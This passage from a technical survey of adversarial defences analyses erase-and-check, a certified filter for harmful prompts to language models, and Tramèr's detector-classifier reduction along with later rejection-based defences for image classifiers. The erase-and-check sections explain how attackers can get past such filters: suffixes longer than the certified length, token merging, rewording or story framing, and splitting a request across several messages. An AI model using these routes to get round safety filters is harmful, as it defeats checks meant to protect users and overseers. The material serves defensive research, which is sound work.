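The extra checks never cause the filter to miss an unperturbed harmful prompt that it would otherwise detect, because it still checks the complete prompt and the shortened versions can only add detections. The third promise also holds for harmful prompts. The certificate covers the empty suffix, so the filter correctly rejects a certified prompt that nobody has altered.

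A harmless prompt has to pass all $d+1$ checks. If the filter wrongly flags a share $r$ of the texts, and its mistakes are independent, the false-rejection rate is

$$1 - (1-r)^{d+1}$$

The table shows the result for a filter that wrongly flags 0.2% of the texts it checks.

| Certified suffix length $d$ | Checks | False rejections |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.2% |
| 10 | 11 | 2.2% |
| 20 | 21 | 4.1% |
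| 30 | 31 | 6.0% |

The checked texts overlap heavily, so the mistakes are unlikely to be independent. If the filter always erred on the same prompts, the rate would stay at 0.2%, and if no prompt caused two mistakes, it would be 4.2% at $d = 20$. But shortened prompts may be harder to judge, as when "How do I kill the weeds in my lawn?" becomes "How do I kill the".

A larger $d$ adds checks and removes none. If the filter always returns the same result for the same text, the false-rejection rate therefore cannot fall as the certified size grows, whatever mistakes the filter makes.

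The other two promises concern prompts that the system accepts. An accepted prompt reaches the language model unchanged, so erase-and-check doesn't affect the response. No certificate covers the share of harmless prompts that the system accepts, so researchers have to measure it.

### Measured detection and false rejections

Kumar and colleagues tried two models as filters. They instructed Llama 2, a general language model, to answer "harmful" or "not harmful", and they trained DistilBERT, a much smaller model, to classify prompts. The harmful prompts were 520 requests from AdvBench, a collection Zou and colleagues made for testing attacks, and ChatGPT wrote 520 harmless ones. They trained DistilBERT on 400 prompts of each kind and kept the other 120 of each for testing.

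| Filter | Harmful prompts certifiably detected | Harmless prompts accepted at $d = 20$ |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 92% | 97% |
| DistilBERT | 100% | 98% |

The detection rates are the same for every $d$ because they are the filter's rates on unperturbed prompts. The procedure greatly improves detection under attack. Without it, DistilBERT detected every unperturbed harmful prompt, but none after GCG had added 12 tokens.

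The DistilBERT figures come from a test set of only 120 harmful and 120 harmless prompts. A filter that misses 1% of harmful prompts would still catch all 120 about 30% of the time. Accepting 98% of the harmless prompts means wrongly rejecting about two, so the true false-rejection rate could plausibly be anywhere from well below 1% to nearly 6%. Because most prompts to a public chatbot are presumably harmless, even a 2% false-rejection rate could produce more false rejections than correct ones.

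An earlier version of the paper reports that, with Llama 2, acceptance of harmless prompts was very high when the filter checked only the complete prompt. Acceptance fell as $d$ grew but stayed above 94% up to $d = 30$. Llama 2 often responded to fragments by asking for clarification. The procedure flags any text for which the response doesn't contain a phrase such as "not harmful", so a request for clarification would count as a flag.

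These long responses also added to the running time. The average rose sharply between $d = 0$ and $d = 10$ and more slowly after that, but stayed within 1.5 seconds per prompt on one graphics processor.

The rise was slower partly because the test prompts were short, averaging about 15 tokens with a maximum of 33. A 15-token prompt has only 14 shortened versions with any text left, so raising $d$ from 20 to 30 adds no checks for it. Including the full prompt, it gets 15 checks, which would produce 3.0% false rejections instead of 4.1% if each check had an independent 0.2% chance of error. Prompts of several hundred tokens would need all the checks, but they may still be easy to recognise as harmless after losing their last 20 tokens. Their false rejection rates could therefore be higher or lower than the measured ones.

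### Training on shortened harmless prompts

DistilBERT's training set included shortened versions of the harmless prompts, all labelled harmless. With these added, harmless examples far outnumbered harmful ones, so Kumar and colleagues repeated the harmful examples and weighted the two classes differently.

Such training can reduce false rejections without weakening the certificate, because the proof only requires the filter to flag the complete harmful request. The filter may label every fragment harmless, including fragments of harmful requests. The instructions for Llama 2 likewise tell it to answer "not harmful" when a request is too short or incomplete.

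Kumar and colleagues conclude that training on shortened prompts can improve performance significantly. DistilBERT did better than Llama 2 on both kinds of prompt, but it is a different model and had also been trained on complete prompts from the same collections. The comparison therefore can't show how much of the improvement came from training on shortened prompts.

### Faster versions without a certificate

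RandEC, a randomised version of the filter, checks the complete prompt and only a random selection of the shortened ones, which saves time but means the proof no longer holds. With $d = 20$ and 30% of the shortened prompts checked, it detected more than 90% of harmful prompts with GCG suffixes, in under 0.03 seconds each. When the suffix has 20 tokens, only one of the shortened prompts is the original request. RandEC selects that one only 30% of the time, so the filter must often have recognised the request with some of the suffix still attached.

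Another version, GreedyEC, repeatedly removes the token whose removal most raises the filter's harmfulness score. After nine removals, it detected over 94% of prompts with suffixes of up to 20 tokens, and it falsely rejected fewer than 4% of harmless prompts.

Both results may be too favourable, because Kumar and colleagues designed the suffixes to fool DistilBERT alone, not to keep working after the defence has removed some of their tokens.

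*Snare* (2026), a later defence against suffix attacks, also relies on measured success rates. It compares twelve defence methods under five attacks. Two of the attacks succeeded against its own method on Vicuna-13B, at rates of 5% and 4%, which the paper attributes to how that model splits text into tokens.

### Tokens added elsewhere

An attacker can also insert tokens in the middle of a request. To certify against one inserted block, the procedure has to try removing each run of up to $d$ consecutive tokens. If the added tokens can be scattered anywhere, it has to try removing every set of up to $d$ tokens. The table gives the number of texts to check for an input of 100 tokens, including the complete input.

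| Added tokens | Growth with input length $n$ | $d = 3$ | $d = 20$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suffix | $d$ | 4 | 21 |
| One block anywhere | $nd$ | 298 | 1,811 |
| Scattered anywhere | $n^d$ | 166,751 | about $7 \times 10^{20}$ |

For $k$ separate blocks, the number grows as $(nd)^k$. In a test on 30 harmless prompts, with blocks of up to six tokens, accuracy fell and running time rose much faster for two blocks than for one.

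The extra checks also increase the risk of false rejections. If each check had an independent 0.2% chance of a mistake, 1,811 checks would reject 97% of harmless prompts. Kumar and colleagues nevertheless report similar results for suffixes, inserted tokens and scattered tokens, so the filter's mistakes must be much rarer than 0.2% or fall mostly on the same few prompts. They knew of no attack at the time that scattered its tokens, and included the case to show that the method could handle it.

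### What the certificate leaves out

The certificate doesn't cover suffixes longer than $d$, although the procedure may still catch them. With $d = 20$ and a 32-token suffix, every checked text still has at least 12 suffix tokens, which was enough for GCG to defeat DistilBERT alone. The attacker would need one suffix that fools the filter at all 21 lengths, which is harder to find, but the proof doesn't rule it out.

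The proof also assumes that the request keeps the same tokens when the attacker adds more. But users submit text, and a suffix that starts with certain letters can merge with the last word of the request into a different token. Removing whole tokens may then never restore the exact request.

The certificate also does not protect harmless prompts from alterations that make them look harmful. Kumar and colleagues argue that users have no reason to get their own prompts rejected. This is reasonable when the user writes the whole prompt, but less so when a chatbot also reads web pages or emails, whose authors might want the prompt rejected.

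A more serious limitation is that the certificate covers added tokens but not changes to the request itself, so an attacker can ask for the same thing in other words or as part of a story. If the filter misses the new version, removing tokens may never produce a text that it flags. A story that contains the plain request word for word could in principle count as two inserted blocks, one before the request and one after. But with a 400-token prompt and blocks of up to 200 tokens, this would take nearly a billion checks.

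Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026), in *Breaking the Assumptions*, tested erase-and-check on 100 prompts of this kind, most of them from public sources. They gave the prompts, which used role-play, invented scenarios and rewording, to six openly available language models. Without a defence, 80 of the 600 attempts succeeded, all on two of the models. With erase-and-check, 79 succeeded, whether the procedure removed up to 10%, 30% or 50% of the prompt.

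The total fits the theory, but the results for individual models suggest a problem with the test. Successful attempts on DeepSeek-R1 rose from 0 to 11 out of 100, and those on Granite 4.1 fell from 56 to 43. A filter that only blocks prompts can't make a model comply more often, and a rise of 11 is too large to be chance. One passage of the paper also describes erase-and-check as a majority vote, so the researchers may have tested a different procedure. The small difference between 80 and 79 is therefore weak evidence about how often the original method would stop such prompts.

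An attacker can also split a harmful request into several messages that each look harmless, so shortening any one of them reveals nothing. Pratap and colleagues tried this against a different defence, which monitors the whole conversation. The attacks succeeded in 42% of 6,000 conversations. Some of these successes were with each of the four models that had refused all 100 single prompts without any defence.

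## Why detection at one size is nearly as hard as classification at half that size

Tramèr invented two claims about CIFAR-10 to show how differently people would react to them. The first is that a classifier has 90% robust accuracy at an ℓ∞ size of 4/255. The second is that a classifier with a detector reaches 90% at 8/255 under the strict count. The first would have met with immediate scepticism, because the best known result at 4/255 without extra training data was about 79%. The second would have been harder to judge, because researchers had no long-standing detector results to compare it with.

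Tramèr proved that you can turn a detector that is robust at one perturbation size into an equally robust classifier at half that size, and vice versa. Both conversions assume that computing time doesn't matter.

### From a detector to a classifier

Take a detector with standard error α and strict robust error β at size ε. The first theorem states that it can be turned into a classifier that never rejects, with

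$$\text{standard error} \le \alpha, \qquad \text{robust error at } \varepsilon/2 \;\le\; \beta$$

The new classifier runs the detector on its input $\hat{x}$, which an attacker may have perturbed. If the detector accepts $\hat{x}$, the classifier outputs the detector's label. Otherwise, it searches all inputs within ε/2 of $\hat{x}$ for one that the detector accepts, and outputs the detector's label for that input. If there is no such input, it guesses.

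To see why this works, picture a circle of radius ε around an unperturbed input $x$ on which the detector is robust. The detector gives every point inside the circle either the correct label or a rejection, and it labels the centre correctly. The attacker moves the input from the centre to $\hat{x}$, at most ε/2 away. Now draw a second circle, of radius ε/2, around $\hat{x}$. It contains $x$, so the search has at least one accepted input to find. It also lies entirely inside the first circle, because any point $x'$ in it satisfies

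$$d(x, x') \;\le\; d(x, \hat{x}) + d(\hat{x}, x') \;\le\; \varepsilon/2 + \varepsilon/2 = \varepsilon$$

where $d$ is the distance. Every accepted input in the second circle therefore has the correct label, whichever one the search finds. The classifier is robust at ε/2 wherever the detector is robust at ε, so its robust error is at most β.

The proof relies on the strict count, which requires the detector to accept $x$ itself. Without this requirement, the detector could reject everything, and a classifier built from it would only guess. *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* later added a penalty for rejecting perturbed inputs that varies with the size of the perturbation.

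Tramèr compares the construction to error-correcting codes. Suppose a sender transmits one bit as either 000 or 111. If noise flips one or two digits, the receiver can detect the error because the result is neither 000 nor 111. The receiver can correct the error only if a single digit flipped, by choosing whichever of 000 and 111 is closer. Similarly, a detector only has to detect that an input was perturbed, while a classifier has to recover the original input's class.

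### From a classifier to a detector

The second theorem converts a classifier with robust error β at ε/2 into a detector whose standard error and strict robust error at ε are both at most β.

The detector runs the classifier on $\hat{x}$ and then searches within ε/2 of $\hat{x}$ for an input that the classifier labels differently. If it finds one, it rejects $\hat{x}$. Otherwise, it outputs the classifier's label for $\hat{x}$.

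Suppose the classifier gives the correct label $y$ to every input within ε/2 of $x$. The detector then accepts $x$ and labels it correctly. For an attack to succeed, the detector would have to accept some $\hat{x}$ within ε of $x$ with a wrong label, which means that the classifier gives this wrong label to everything within ε/2 of $\hat{x}$. But the two circles of radius ε/2, one around $x$ and one around $\hat{x}$, share at least the midpoint

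$$x^* = \frac{x + \hat{x}}{2}$$

The classifier would have to give the midpoint two labels at once, so the attack is impossible.

Tramèr states the theorem for any metric, but the midpoint it relies on doesn't always exist. For ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ on continuous inputs, halving a perturbation also halves its size. But ℓ0 counts altered values, so a perturbation that alters one value can't be split into two smaller ones. With ε = 1, the search radius is 0.5, which allows no change, so the detector never rejects anything. An attacker who can fool the classifier by altering one value can then fool the detector too. The theorem does hold under ℓ0 when ε is even, because the altered values can be divided into two equal groups. *Two Heads are Better than One* (Palumbo, Guo and colleagues, 2023), a later extension, explicitly requires that the permitted perturbations split into equal smaller steps.

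The first theorem needs only the triangle inequality used above, not a midpoint. But even that inequality fails for stickers and other patches if their size is the number of adjacent pixels they cover, because two small patches in opposite corners make a combined change that no patch of twice the size could produce. Tramèr leaves such attacks as an open problem.

### The price on unperturbed inputs

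The two constructions treat unperturbed inputs very differently. The classifier built from a detector keeps every label the detector gives, so it is at least as accurate as the detector. It may be more accurate, because it also labels inputs that the detector falsely rejects.

The detector built from a classifier correctly labels an unperturbed input only if the classifier is right everywhere within ε/2 of that input. Its accuracy on unperturbed inputs therefore drops to the classifier's robust accuracy at ε/2. It gives the inputs it accepts the same labels as the classifier does, but it may reject many others.

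The classifier in the five-image example from the beginning scored 80% at size zero, 40% at 4/255 and 20% at 8/255. A detector built from it with a search radius of 4/255 would score 40% at size zero and at least 40% at 8/255. Since a robustness curve can't rise, the detector's curve is flat between these sizes. The detector is worse than the classifier on unperturbed images but better at 8/255, so their curves cross.

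Laidlaw and Feizi's rule of abstaining within distance γ of a boundary shows why half of ε is the right search radius. With $F$ as before (the share of inputs closer to the boundary than a given distance), the strict robust error is at most

$$F\big(\max(\gamma,\; \varepsilon - \gamma)\big)$$

The bound is lowest at γ = ε/2, where it equals the classifier's robust error at half the attack size.

Their CIFAR-10 results at 8/255 fit this. With an abstention zone of 8/255, the strict robust error is at least 50.3%. With a zone of 4/255, it is at least 37.1%, and would be exactly that if the method measured distances exactly.

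### The 79% figure today

The best robust accuracy at 4/255 is probably higher now than when Tramèr wrote, but neither RobustBench nor Scionis and colleagues give an exact figure for that size.

RobustBench's leading network, trained with 300 million additional synthetic images, has 93.68% accuracy on unperturbed images and 73.71% at 8/255. Linear interpolation gives about 84% at 4/255. This is only an estimate, but the classifier that scored 79% at 4/255 also lost accuracy fairly evenly, with 85% at 2/255 and 59% at 10/255. If the estimate is right, a claimed 90% would exceed the best classifier's accuracy by about six points instead of eleven.

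For a detector tested at 16/255, we can make the comparison without estimating. It should be compared with classifiers at 8/255, where the best score is 73.71%. RADAR, the detector that Lapid and colleagues trained against adaptive attacks, is a good test. For a classifier with a 7.6% error, 5% false rejections and the highest reported attack success of 6%, the strict robust accuracy at 16/255 would be at least

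$$100\% - (7.6\% + 5\% + 6\%) = 81.4\%$$

This implies a classifier with 81.4% robust accuracy at 8/255, almost eight points above the record. If the true attack success rate were 17%, the rate measured at a smaller perturbation size against the weakest detector, the implied robust accuracy would be 70.4%, below the record. Weak attacks could therefore explain why RADAR appears to do better than any known classifier.

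The same calculation for Vashagh and Razavi-Far's verifier gives a robust accuracy of at least 30.4% at 8/255. This implies only that a classifier with 30.4% robust accuracy exists at 4/255. Existing classifiers already do far better, so their result is not surprising in this respect.

### Fourteen detector papers

Tramèr applied this comparison to 14 published detectors. He chose papers that reported either a robust error or matching rates of missed attacks and false rejections. He couldn't convert results from papers that gave only a single score averaged over all detector thresholds, so the 14 are not a random sample of the field.

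The table shows ten of the results, with each detector under its first developer's surname. The implied accuracies are minimums, because adding the error rates may count some images twice.

| Detector | Data | Size tested | Implied accuracy at half the size | Comparison classifier at half the size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ma (2018) | MNIST | ℓ2, 4.2 | 99% | 72% |
| Yin | CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 1.7 | 90% | 66% |
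| Feinman | CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 2.7 | 43% | 36% |
| Miller | CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 2.9 | 75% | 30% |
| Roth | CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 66% | 79% |
| Lee | CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 20/255 | 81% | 59% |
| Li | CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 26/255 | 80% | 44% |
| Jha | ImageNet | ℓ∞, 2/255 | 30% | 55% |
| Hendrycks | ImageNet | ℓ∞, 10/255 | 76% | 30% |
| Yu | ImageNet | ℓ∞, 26/255 | 7% | 5% |

The results in 12 of the 14 papers, all except Roth's and Jha's, implied a classifier better than any Tramèr knew of. Tramèr describes the implied classifiers as far beyond the state of the art. That is fair for nine of them, which beat the best known classifier by at least 11 points on some test, but the other three were ahead by only two, four and seven points.

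None of the papers claimed a breakthrough in robust classification. Tramèr recalls the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's suggestion that a mathematical proof may be mistaken if its method would also prove something much stronger that the author never discusses.

One result can be ruled out even without using the theorem. Raghuram and colleagues tested a detector on MNIST with ℓ2 changes of up to 8.9, and their figures imply a strict robust accuracy of at least 74%. But 8.9 is much larger than the average distance from a digit to the nearest digit with a different label, so an attacker could often replace one digit with another.

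Most of the papers had tested only fixed attacks that ignored the detector. Tramèr treats those results as estimates of the worst case. A developer who claimed only to catch the tested attacks would not be claiming, even implicitly, to have a robust classifier. But the audit's warning about robustness is consistent with other results, since Carlini and Wagner and others broke many of these detectors with stronger attacks, some before the audit and some after.

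Classifiers have improved, which makes some of the old claims about detectors less remarkable. The best of the ten ImageNet networks in the 2026 comparison kept 54.1% accuracy at 4/255, almost as much as Tramèr's comparison network kept at 1/255. One ImageNet detector in the audit implied 68% accuracy at 1/255, which may now be achievable. The claims at larger sizes still look implausible. The detectors by Lee and Li imply about 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 10/255 and 13/255, while no classifier in the RobustBench ranking exceeds 73.71% even at 8/255.

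### Certified detectors and the factor of two

Certified results are a useful comparison because weak attacks can't inflate them. The best certified classifier Tramèr cites has 39% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 4/255. By the second theorem, this classifier implies a slow detector with at least 39% at 8/255, where Sheikholeslami and colleagues' jointly trained detector reached 37%. At 16/255, the implied detector has 33% and theirs has 32%.

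Tramèr sees this close match as support for the factor of two, but he admits that the comparison means less for certified defences, because a defence with unlimited computing time could certify many more images by checking every permitted change. The theorem's figures also use the strict count, while the joint detector's figures appear to use the loose one.

A stronger certified classifier gives a better detector, and sometimes a fast one. None of SortNet's scores can change by more than the input does. If the highest score exceeds the second-highest by more than 16/255, an input change of up to 8/255 can't alter the label, because each score moves by at most 8/255. A system could run SortNet once on each input and reject those without that lead. This quick test replaces the slow search in the second construction, and the midpoint argument still applies to the inputs it accepts.

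SortNet has certificates for 40.39% of CIFAR-10 images at 8/255. If all these certificates come from such a test, the system would correctly label at least that share of unperturbed images and have a strict robust accuracy of at least 40.39% at 16/255. The network with several abstain classes trained for 16/255 reaches at most 33.75% on either measure. A good certified classifier with a simple rejection rule can therefore do better than a detector trained for the task.

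### Whether a slow classifier proves anything

Nobody could run the classifier from the first theorem. Within 4/255 of a typical CIFAR-10 image, each of the 3,072 colour values can take nine levels, which gives about $10^{2931}$ images to search. So a detector could be excellent in practice without giving anyone a usable classifier.

The number somewhat overstates the difficulty, because the classifier can use any accepted image within range, not just the closest one. A gradient search might find one quickly, but this isn't guaranteed, and Tramèr thinks an efficient general construction is unlikely.

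Tramèr's main reply is that computing time doesn't seem to be what limits robust classifiers. For a simple artificial problem, Schmidt and colleagues proved in 2018 that robust classification requires more data than ordinary classification, however much computation is available. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training can reach 100% robust accuracy on the training images, but extending this robustness to new images is difficult. The classifier in the theorem uses a trained detector without changing it and needs no additional training data. It uses its extra computation only when it labels an input, and Tramèr expects this to be less useful than unlimited computation during training.

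This makes a strong detector claim surprising, though not necessarily false. Robust classifiers should be possible, since people can recognise slightly altered images, but it would be surprising if a simple statistical test on a network's internal values produced one without any new data.

The reduction also extends some limits on classifiers to detectors. If no classifier can combine a certain standard error with a certain robust error at size ε, then no detector can combine them at size 2ε under the strict count. (Tramèr's paper prints ε/2 here, but his theorem gives 2ε.) Limits that come from computing time don't carry over. For example, researchers have constructed artificial problems in which a robust classifier exists but is too hard to compute, and a fast robust detector might still exist for them.

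Newer theoretical work weakens the assumption that extra computation is of little use. In *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* (2025), Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss prove that a defence that computes more after seeing the input can be strictly stronger than every defence that publishes a fixed model. Tramèr's slow classifier is a defence of this kind, since it searches after the input arrives. The theoretical work grew out of Gluch and Goldwasser's *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning* (2025), which compares detecting adversarial inputs with limiting their effects.

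The result depends on several cryptographic assumptions, and Gluch and colleagues use it to draw a conclusion about generative tasks, so it doesn't show that more computation would help on CIFAR-10. But it does show that we can't dismiss the objection in general. For image classifiers, Tramèr's comparison is still a good reason to test a detector harder, though it can't replace an attack that breaks the detector.

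### Using the test inputs

Palumbo and colleagues use the second construction to build a transductive defence, in which the learner receives the test inputs, unlabelled and possibly already attacked, before it chooses a model.

Suppose an attacker has moved an input from $x$ to $\hat{x}$, a distance of at most ε, and let $z$ be the point one third of the way from $x$ to $\hat{x}$. If a classifier gives the correct label everywhere within ε/3 of $z$, then a detector that rejects inputs within ε/3 of a decision boundary can't accept $\hat{x}$ with a wrong label. The distance from $z$ to $\hat{x}$ is at most 2ε/3, so the regions of radius ε/3 around them share a point, and the classifier can't give that point two labels.

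The theorem for transduction with rejection requires that a classifier with no robust errors at 2ε/3 exists. An earlier theorem for transduction without rejection requires one at 2ε, so adding rejection allows perturbations three times as large on the same data. But the learner has no access to $x$ or $z$, so it has to search for a model whose prediction stays the same throughout a larger region around $\hat{x}$, and it may not find one.

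The practical version replaces the exact search with an ordinary gradient attack. For CIFAR-10 at 8/255, it rejects an input if this attack can change the predicted label with a perturbation of at most 2/255. It reached 73.9% robust accuracy, compared with 54.1% for the best tested method using only transduction and 44.8% for ordinary adversarial training.

Palumbo and colleagues consider this result more credible because it is below Tramèr's 79%, which they call a theoretical upper bound. But 79% was the best known accuracy for a classifier at 4/255, and Tramèr's theorem covers fixed models, not models that adapt to the test inputs. Palumbo and colleagues also use a small network, so a fairer comparison would use the accuracy of the same kind of network at 4/255.

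How much each part of the method contributes is also unclear. Accuracy fell to 51.6% without rejection but only to 72.5% without training on the test inputs, so rejection seems to matter far more. However, the attacker in both tests had to practise on substitute models instead of the final one. For a fixed model with rejection that the attacker could target directly, the paper reports 63.4% accuracy in one table and 45.8% in another. If the lower figure is right, rejection adds only one point to the accuracy of ordinary adversarial training, and much of the 73.9% may come from hiding the final model from the attacker.

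## Charging for rejection according to perturbation size

Under the strict count, rejecting an image carries no penalty if an attacker has changed it by even one brightness level. *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection*, by Chen, Raghuram and colleagues, gives an example of how much a network's score can benefit from this. On MNIST, with changes of up to 0.4, a confidence-calibrated network rejected only 1.8% of unperturbed digits and had a strict robust accuracy of 75.5%. But for 99.3% of the digits, a change of at most 0.02, about five brightness levels, was enough to make the network reject them.

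Such rejections matter if someone has to deal with them. If a self-driving car rejects a slightly altered speed-limit sign, a person may have to take over, so an attacker can cause trouble even without being able to cause a wrong label. False rejection of an unperturbed image is the extreme case, where the perturbation has size zero.

*Revisiting Adversarial Robustness of Classifiers with a Reject Option*, an earlier paper by the same group, proposed a metric that counts rejecting small perturbations as an error. The 2023 work generalises this to penalties that vary with the size of the perturbation.

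### A cost that depends on size

A rejection loss $\ell(r)$ gives the cost of rejecting an image that an attacker has changed by $r$. It lies between 0 and 1, where 1 is the cost of a wrong label, and it never rises as $r$ grows. Chen and colleagues use two shapes. The step loss is 1 up to a chosen fraction $\alpha_0$ of the attacker's limit ε and 0 beyond it. The ramp loss falls gradually:

$$\ell(r) = \left(1 - \frac{r}{\varepsilon}\right)^t$$

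A larger $t$ makes it fall faster. The total robust loss is the average cost when the attacker picks the most expensive permitted change for each image:

$$L_\varepsilon(f) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|x'-x\| \le \varepsilon} c(x')\Big], \qquad c(x') = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } f(x') = y \\ \ell(\|x'-x\|) & \text{if } f(x') = \bot \\ 1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

If an attacker can change an image so that the model accepts it and labels it wrongly, the loss for that image is 1. Otherwise, the loss depends on the smallest change that makes the model reject the image, because that rejection has the highest loss.

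Suppose the perturbation limit is 8/255 and we test model A on 100 images. An attacker can force a wrong label on 40 of them. The other 60 never get a wrong label, but small changes can make the model reject them. The table compares a step loss that ends at 2/255 with a ramp loss with $t = 1$.

| Smallest change that causes rejection | Images | Cost of each, step | Cost of each, ramp |
|---|---|---|---|
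| 1/255 | 20 | 1 | 0.875 |
| 4/255 | 20 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 6/255 | 20 | 0 | 0.25 |

Adding the 40 wrong labels gives Model A a total robust loss of 60% with the step and 72.5% with the ramp. Model B never rejects, and an attacker can force a wrong label on 65 of the 100 images, so its loss is 65% under both. A is therefore better under the step, and B is better under the ramp. With $t = 2$, the ramp falls faster and A's loss drops to 61.6%, which makes A better under the ramp too.

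### One curve for every loss

Since users may have different losses, Chen and colleagues recommend publishing a curve from which anyone can calculate the total for their own:

$$s(\alpha) = \Pr\big[\, f(x') \ne y \text{ for some } \|x'-x\| \le \alpha\varepsilon \ \text{ or } \ f(x'') \notin \{y, \bot\} \text{ for some } \|x''-x\| \le \varepsilon \,\big]$$

$\alpha$ runs from 0 to 1. Unlike the robustness curves in earlier sections, this curve keeps the attacker's limit fixed and varies the perturbation size up to which a rejection counts as an error. It equals the strict robust error at $\alpha = 0$, and at $\alpha = 1$ every rejection is an error, as for an ordinary classifier.

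For a step loss, the total robust loss is the height of the curve at $\alpha_0$. For a ramp with $t = 1$, it is the area under the curve, and larger values of $t$ give more weight to small changes. For model A, the curve starts at 40% and rises to 60% at 1/255, 80% at 4/255 and 100% at 6/255. The area under it is the 72.5% found above.

### When rejection helps

The theoretical analysis starts from an ordinary two-class classifier and rejects every input within δε of its decision boundary. Tramèr's detector is the case where δ is one half. An image at distance $d$ from the boundary has to meet two conditions:

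- To keep its correct label after a change of αε, it must still be outside the rejection zone, so $d$ must exceed $(\alpha+\delta)\varepsilon$.
- To be safe from an accepted wrong label, as under Laidlaw and Feizi's rule, $d$ must exceed $(1-\delta)\varepsilon$.

The error $s(\alpha)$ is therefore at most the original classifier's robust error at the larger of these two distances. Chen and colleagues prove that no better bound holds in general. A wider zone helps with the second condition but hurts with the first. The best compromise is δ = (1 − α)/2, which makes both distances equal to

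$$\frac{1+\alpha}{2}\,\varepsilon$$

If only rejections of unperturbed images count as errors, the original classifier needs to be robust at half the attack size, which is Tramèr's factor of two. If every rejection counts, it needs to be robust at the full attack size, so rejecting inputs doesn't help. Between these cases, the required size rises slowly: for attacks of up to 8/255, counting rejections of images perturbed by up to 0.8/255 raises it from 4/255 to only 4.4/255.

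How much rejection helps also depends on how far the images lie from the decision boundary. Suppose the perturbation limit is 8/255, the rejection zone extends 2/255 from the boundary, the ramp has $t = 1$, and the original classifier labels every unperturbed image correctly. Without rejection, an image 7/255 from the boundary has a loss of 1, because an attacker can push it across. With rejection, the attacker can only get it rejected, which takes a change of 5/255 and gives a loss of 0.375. An image at 9/255 is safe without rejection but has a loss of 0.125 with it, because a change of 7/255 moves the image into the zone. For images between 6/255 and 10/255, rejection halves the loss if they are spread evenly, but increases it if nearly all of them lie beyond 8/255.

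### Rejecting when nearby predictions disagree

The proposed defence, consistent prediction-based rejection (CPR), approximates this rule for a real network. It needs a base classifier that already has some robustness, for example from adversarial training or TRADES. For each incoming image, it does the following:

1. The base classifier predicts a label.
2. Starting from the image, a gradient attack takes $m$ steps of size $\eta$ that make this label less likely, without moving any colour value by more than a limit called the consistency radius.
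3. The classifier labels the result. If the two labels differ, CPR rejects the image. If they agree, CPR outputs the label.

For CIFAR-10, Chen and colleagues used ten steps of 0.001 and a radius of 0.0055, or about 1.4/255. For MNIST, they used 20 steps of 0.01 and a radius of 0.1. They chose each radius so that CPR rejected about 5% of correctly labelled validation images for CIFAR-10 and 1% for MNIST. Neither the training nor the rejection rule uses a rejection loss.

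Laidlaw and Feizi had already proposed rejecting images close to a boundary, and Chen and colleagues describe their work as the first systematic implementation and test of this idea. The defence is slow because its ten steps require ten forward and ten backward passes through the network, in addition to the two predictions. It also has no certificate.

### Attacking both the label and the rejection

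Measuring the total robust loss requires two kinds of attack, one to find a small change that makes the defence reject the image and one to find any permitted change that makes it accept a wrong label. CPR accepts a wrong label only if the label stays the same after CPR's own gradient attack on the image. Chen and colleagues therefore searched for images on which the network is confident in the same wrong label before and after CPR's attack. The steps of that attack have no usable gradient, so the researchers treated them as leaving the image unchanged when calculating gradients.

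On CIFAR-10, this attack reduced the strict robust accuracy of CPR with adversarial training to 57.4%, compared with 60.7% for AutoAttack. The choice of attack mattered far more for rejections. With TRADES on MNIST, one attack failed to get 7.6% of digits either mislabeled or rejected, and another failed on 0.4%. The final results combine all the attacks, each run with 200 steps and several restarts.

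The researchers also attacked the confidence-calibrated network with a search for high-confidence wrong labels. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, its strict robust accuracy fell from 43.7% under its developers' attack to 27.7% under this search. At 16/255, it fell from 38.2% to 8.8%. Much of the network's apparent resistance to larger perturbations was therefore due to the weakness of its developers' attack.

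### Results on CIFAR-10

The first two numeric columns in the table are for unperturbed images. The middle columns give the total robust loss at 8/255, and the last gives the strict error at 16/255. The step loss ends at 1.2/255, and the ramp has $t = 1$.

| Method | Correct | Rejected | Strict error | Step | Ramp | Strict error, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, no rejection | 84.8% | 0% | 52.4% | 52.4% | 52.4% | 89.2% |
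| Adversarial training, confidence threshold | 78.8% | 13.0% | 50.0% | 50.1% | 51.5% | 89.5% |
| TRADES, confidence threshold | 78.3% | 9.6% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.7% | 84.9% |
| Confidence-calibrated training | 84.7% | 9.1% | 72.3% | 100.0% | 99.2% | 91.2% |
| Corrected confidence (Pang) | 78.6% | 12.1% | 51.2% | 51.3% | 52.4% | 88.7% |
| Abstain class | 86.3% | 2.1% | 53.3% | 53.3% | 53.3% | 90.5% |
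| Adversarial training, CPR | 80.5% | 9.6% | 43.3% | 43.3% | 46.4% | 82.9% |
| TRADES, CPR | 78.0% | 9.6% | 42.9% | 42.9% | 45.7% | 78.1% |

CPR has the lowest total robust loss in every column. With adversarial training, it reduces the strict error by 9.1 points but lowers accuracy on unperturbed images by 4.3 points. The comparison with the abstain class provides little evidence about the certified networks described earlier, because Chen and colleagues trained their networks on attacks instead of interval bounds.

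According to the abstract, CPR reduces the loss on CIFAR-10 by at least 7.3%. This is a relative reduction, equal to 6.2 percentage points in the closest case. The robustness tests used 1,000 images and each network was trained once, so small differences between methods are weak evidence that one is better.

Accepted images always keep the base classifier's label. The false-rejection rate is a measured average. The 9.6% in the table is higher than the 5% used to set the radius because it includes mislabelled images. Of the images that the adversarially trained network mislabels without an attack, CPR rejects only about a third.

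The confidence-calibrated network has the opposite weakness. Counting rejections of perturbations up to 0.4/255 as errors raises its loss from 72.3% to 100%. An 8-bit image can't store changes that small, but the loss is also 100% with the step at 1.2/255, which allows changes of a full brightness level.

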